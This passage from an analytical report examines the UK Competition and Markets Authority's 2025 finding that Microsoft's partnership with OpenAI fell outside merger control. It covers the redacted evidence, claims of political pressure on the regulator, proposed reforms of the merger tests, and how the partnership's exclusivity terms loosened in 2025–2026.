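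The compute terms were also only six weeks old. The CMA had stressed that it would look at commercial reality as well as formal terms, but nobody could yet know how Microsoft would use its right of first refusal. In its summary, the CMA wrote that it had reached its conclusion "particularly in light of" the changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. The full assessment gives these changes less weight, treating them as one of several signs of independence. They probably made a difficult case easier to decide, since the funding round and the findings on November 2023 were already evidence against control. It is unknown whether the CMA would have reached the same result in December 2024, before the changes.

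### What the redactions hide

The redactions hide more of the evidence for control than of the evidence against it. Most of the evidence for control came from internal documents and OpenAI's confidential submissions, while most of the evidence against it was already public, including the board appointments, the funding round, ChatGPT Enterprise and the Google Drive feature. Readers can therefore check the reasons for closing the case fairly well, but can see only an outline of the reasons for continuing it.

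US court records supply a few of the missing details. The most useful is a ruling in Musk's lawsuit, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the size of the 2021 investment and the same figure as the press for the 2024 investment.

| What the CMA redacted | What the US court records add |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment of March 2021 | $2 billion, according to FindLaw |
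| Microsoft's investment of October 2024 | $750 million, according to FindLaw |
| Microsoft's further right under the 2023 agreement | GeekWire describes approval rights over major decisions; whether this is the same right is unclear |
| Microsoft's conduct before the January 2023 agreements | GeekWire describes the revenue target; whether the CMA relied on it is unclear |

The missing amounts matter least, because nobody disputed that Microsoft was the largest investor. The important gaps concern what Microsoft threatened, withheld or refused, and how OpenAI responded. The court exhibits don't fill these gaps well, because Musk's lawyers selected them to support his case. Notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 include the words "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed referred to OpenAI. Without the rest of the discussion, the words could describe Microsoft's power or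 express a worry about how the partnership looked. The US FTC had also obtained confidential documents from both companies, but its staff combined or anonymised details where necessary to protect business secrets.

### What the CMA left undecided

The CMA found no change of control, so it did not decide whether the partnership met the turnover or share-of-supply test, or whether a reference would have come within the four-month limit. The £100 million turnover threshold was a little under 4% of OpenAI's 2024 worldwide revenue of about $3.5 billion, at that year's exchange rates, but the CMA redacted OpenAI's UK revenue.

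The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition in the UK, and wrote that its conclusion that it lacked jurisdiction was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership.

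## Reactions and developments since the decision

### The dispute over political pressure

Much of the public argument in March 2025 was about whether the CMA was still independent of the government. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that ministers had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January because they were unhappy with his response to their call for ideas to raise economic growth. They appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, as interim chair. In February the government instructed the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions".

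Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the digital rights group Foxglove, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then decided, within weeks of Gurr's arrival, that everything was fine. She took this as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

The CMA referred the BBC to a LinkedIn article by Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers. Bamford wrote that nobody should read the findings as giving the partnership "a clean bill of health", and that the CMA had to stay within the limits Parliament had set. He acknowledged that the inquiry had taken a long time and attributed this to the companies' changing relationship. Microsoft welcomed the outcome and said the partnership promoted competition and innovation.

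Bamford was right that the CMA had not found everything to be fine, but Curling was not alone in concluding that it had. Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* also reported that the CMA had "cleared" the relationship. In the same article, Alex Haffner, a competition partner at the law firm Fladgate, said that the CMA had decided on "purely procedural grounds". That description is slightly too strong, because the CMA did assess a substantive question, how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI, though it never assessed the effect on competition.

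Foxglove's argument depends on timing, which a change in the partnership itself explains just as well. Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity over compute in the same month that the government replaced Bokkerink, and the CMA's summary relied heavily on the new compute terms. Gurr's career at Amazon is also a weak reason to expect favours for Microsoft, because the two companies compete in cloud services and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Amazon did have an interest in a lenient approach to AI partnerships generally, but the CMA had already closed its case on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024.

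The BBC noted that the CMA had reached similar "found not to qualify" decisions on other AI partnerships while Bokkerink was chair, so it did not need a new chair to conclude that a partnership of this kind fell outside merger law. But the comparison is limited. At least two of those cases were easier to close because the CMA found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral AI and that Google had none over Anthropic. The CMA was also under some political pressure in 2024. In October, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, suggested in a speech to investors that the CMA was not taking growth seriously enough, as Macfarlanes recounts in *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham’s premiership*.

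Showing that politics changed the result would require something like an earlier draft with the opposite conclusion, or evidence that Gurr or a minister had intervened. Foxglove's comments to the BBC contained neither. But political pressure can affect a decision without any instruction. The CMA had to judge where a high degree of influence turned into control, and it chose when to decide. Officials who had just seen ministers remove their chair had an obvious reason to resolve doubts in favour of closing the case. The public evidence is not enough to show whether they did.

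The CMA intervened less in the following year. Macfarlanes reports that it reviewed fewer mergers and cleared some that might have needed remedies a few years earlier. In 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee confirmed Gurr as permanent chair, but it had reservations about the low level of intervention in mergers and asked ministers to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions. These developments make Foxglove's view of the CMA's general direction more plausible, but they are poor evidence about the Microsoft–OpenAI decision, which came near the start of the change and concerned a case with its own facts.

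### The complaint about length

Some competition lawyers thought the CMA had done too much. The law firm Weil criticised it for putting the companies through a 15-month investigation "only to determine it had no jurisdiction". Weil counted four such cases among the five AI partnerships, with investigations lasting between two and fifteen months. It does not say whether it advised any of the companies. Firms that act for merging companies generally have an interest in a narrower and more predictable regime, although that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

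In the CMA's partial defence, it could not have answered the question of de facto control on the first day, because the answer depended on internal documents and on how the companies behaved towards each other. Bamford's explanation is less convincing for the inquiry as a whole, because two companies in a fast-growing industry will always be renegotiating something, so waiting for the relationship to settle gives an inquiry no natural end. Almost all of the work also took place before the 40-day limit began.

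Weil added that some would see the decision as a missed opportunity to explain when an AI partnership might harm competition in neighbouring markets. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the complaint about the inquiry's length, because a proper analysis of harm would have needed evidence from rivals and customers and would probably have taken longer.

### Reform of the merger tests

On 17 March 2025, twelve days after the decision, the government announced that it would consult on changing the law. Weil reports that the plans covered "uncertainty" in the share-of-supply and material influence tests. The CMA had already proposed in February to clarify its approach to jurisdiction, so the OpenAI case did not prompt this reform by itself.

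The consultation, the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* (2026), ran from 20 January to 31 March 2026. At present the CMA can consider any factor it finds relevant when it assesses material influence. The government proposed to replace that discretion with a closed list in statute, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* sets out:

- shareholdings or voting rights, for example of 15% or more, alone or combined with other factors;
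- board seats or the right to appoint directors;
- vetoes or votes on strategic matters;
- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

The last item would cover most of what mattered in the OpenAI case, since the compute contract and the technology licence were commercial arrangements and Microsoft's funding was a financial one. Macfarlanes calls the category "extremely expansive" and concludes that the CMA would still have had grounds for its inquiries into AI partnerships.

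The events of November 2023 are harder to fit into the list. Microsoft's offer of jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff was neither a right over OpenAI nor an arrangement with it, and Microsoft had a say in the choice of directors through conversations with Altman. The CMA might cover such conduct under the first item, which allows it to combine a shareholding with other factors. But Microsoft then held a capped claim on profits with few votes attached, so this would depend on how the statute defined a shareholding.

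The government also proposed to narrow the share-of-supply test. The CMA would lose its power to measure a share by any criterion it considered appropriate, and would have to use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or the number of workers. It would still choose which good or service to measure.

Lawyers doubt that any of this would restrict the CMA much. Norton Rose Fulbright thinks the changes are unlikely to make a significant difference in practice. In *UK-centric deals remain a priority for the UK Competition and Markets Authority*, Bristows expects the CMA to keep using its wide discretion to find jurisdiction over deals that raise competition issues. Macfarlanes even considers the list broader than the CMA's existing guidance, because access to confidential strategic information is a new concept in this area and many passive investors have it.

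The CMA's own reaction supports these doubts. In its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA backed closed lists for both material influence and de facto control, wanted no factors added, and described the proposals as in line with its current practice. A regulator that expected to lose many cases because of such a limit would be unlikely to welcome it so readily. None of the merger proposals that Macfarlanes describes would change the four-month limit, which did more than the definition of influence to keep the OpenAI partnership outside the CMA's jurisdiction.

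The government's proposal to change who decides merger cases could matter more. When the CMA sends a merger for in-depth investigation, a group drawn from a panel of independent members decides the case, and the law bars the CMA's board, including its chair and chief executive, from taking part. The government wants to replace the panel with committees of the board or sub-committees that the board appoints. At least half of their members would be non-executive directors or outside experts.

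The CMA strongly supports this change. It argues that the board, whose policy partly reflects the government's steer, could then ensure that decision-makers consider that policy while still deciding each case on its facts. Macfarlanes warns that this closer accountability to ministers could leave decisions more open to government pressure and lobbying. The CMA objected to another proposal, which would give ministers a formal role in more of its guidance, citing in part its status as an independent authority.

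The new model would not have affected the OpenAI case, because the CMA closed it before the in-depth stage and the panel never considered it. If a future AI partnership reaches that stage, critics could link the CMA's leadership to the decision more directly than Foxglove could in 2025.

### The Competition Reform Bill

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill on 13 May 2026 in the King's Speech, its legislative plan for the parliamentary session. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the Bill will clarify the tests for jurisdiction, change how the CMA takes major decisions, and allow more time to agree remedies early in a merger case, with the final details depending on the outcome of the consultation. The next day, the Leader of the House of Commons included the Bill in UK Parliament's *Government’s Legislative Programme 2026*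 (2026).

Two months later, in July, Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister. The House of Lords Library (2026), in a briefing for a September debate, considered it unclear how far he would follow the previous government's programme. Early signs pointed to continuity on competition policy. Menon (2026) reported in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy* that the new government had kept the pro-growth steer to the CMA.

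The UK government was still analysing responses to its consultation at the end of October 2026, according to *Refining our competition regime*. The closed list of factors for assessing material influence was therefore still a proposal, and the CMA could consider any factor it thought relevant.

### How the partnership loosened

The partnership has changed faster than the law. Computing reported that on 4 March 2025, the day before the CMA's decision, a US federal judge refused Elon Musk's request to halt OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary for-profit company while his lawsuit continued. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%.

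Microsoft already had material influence, so that stake could not create a new merger at that level. The CMA would again have had to show that Microsoft's influence had risen to de facto control, and the commercial terms were moving away from that.

As part of the same settlement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute business, about nine months after acquiring it. In return for this and other terms, OpenAI remained a very large customer. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, by the technology journalist Foley (2026), reports that OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft later disclosed a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, of which 45%, or about $280 billion, came from OpenAI. These orders give Microsoft a strong reason to keep OpenAI as a customer, as well as a hold over its computing supply.

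Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. The new terms (OpenAI, 2026) removed much of the exclusivity that had worried the CMA.

| Subject | When the CMA decided in March 2025 | After the agreement of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal since October 2025; Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
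| Sales through other clouds | Microsoft was the exclusive compute supplier for OpenAI's API | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, but they normally launch first on Azure |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with some exceptions | Non-exclusive, lasting until 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | The companies shared revenue | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

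OpenAI was already doing some of this. According to Foley, it had agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 it made a larger agreement with Amazon. Amazon's cloud division became the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity based on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested.

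Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to terms that allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud. The Amazon deal is a clearer example of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's apparent wishes than any in the published part of the CMA's decision. It supports the view that Microsoft did not control OpenAI by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2023, when OpenAI had no other compute supplier or investor on Microsoft's scale.

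The April agreement also reduced the harm that Microsoft's remaining influence could do. The CMA had feared that rival cloud providers would lose customers because they could not offer OpenAI's models, but they now can. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expected the new terms to "help distract regulators" concerned about customers being locked in to Microsoft. But Microsoft keeps a large shareholding, a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence that lasts for years, so it still has reasons to care how OpenAI competes with it.

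### Strategic market status for Microsoft's business software

The CMA has turned to Microsoft's own products under a different law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act allows the CMA to give a powerful company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. These powers came into force at the start of 2025, more than a year after the CMA began examining the OpenAI partnership.

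On 16 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to give Microsoft this status for its business software ecosystem. The consultation has closed, and the CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

The main advantage of this route is that the CMA does not have to show that Microsoft controls OpenAI or that their relationship has changed. The four-month limit on merger cases also does not apply. The CMA can directly examine how Microsoft uses its position in business software, whether the AI in its products comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself.

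A designation could let the CMA address one of the harms it had feared in the merger inquiry, namely that rival office software would fall behind as Microsoft built the best models into its own. If the final designation covers the relevant products, the CMA could consider rules on how Microsoft bundles its Copilot assistants with other software, or on how well competing AI tools work with that software. Merger control would instead have dealt with the link between the two companies, for example by limiting Microsoft's rights over OpenAI.

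Conduct rules for Microsoft would not settle who controls OpenAI or require OpenAI, a separate company, to supply Microsoft's rivals. A case about business software is also poorly suited to addressing the CMA's concern about compute. The CMA's cloud market investigation had recommended a strategic market status investigation into the largest cloud providers, but Macfarlanes reported in summer 2026 that the CMA had not followed that recommendation.

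Designation alone would not change Microsoft's conduct, because the CMA would still have to choose and impose specific requirements. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA accepted informal commitments instead of imposing binding rules in some of its earlier cases under the 2024 Act.
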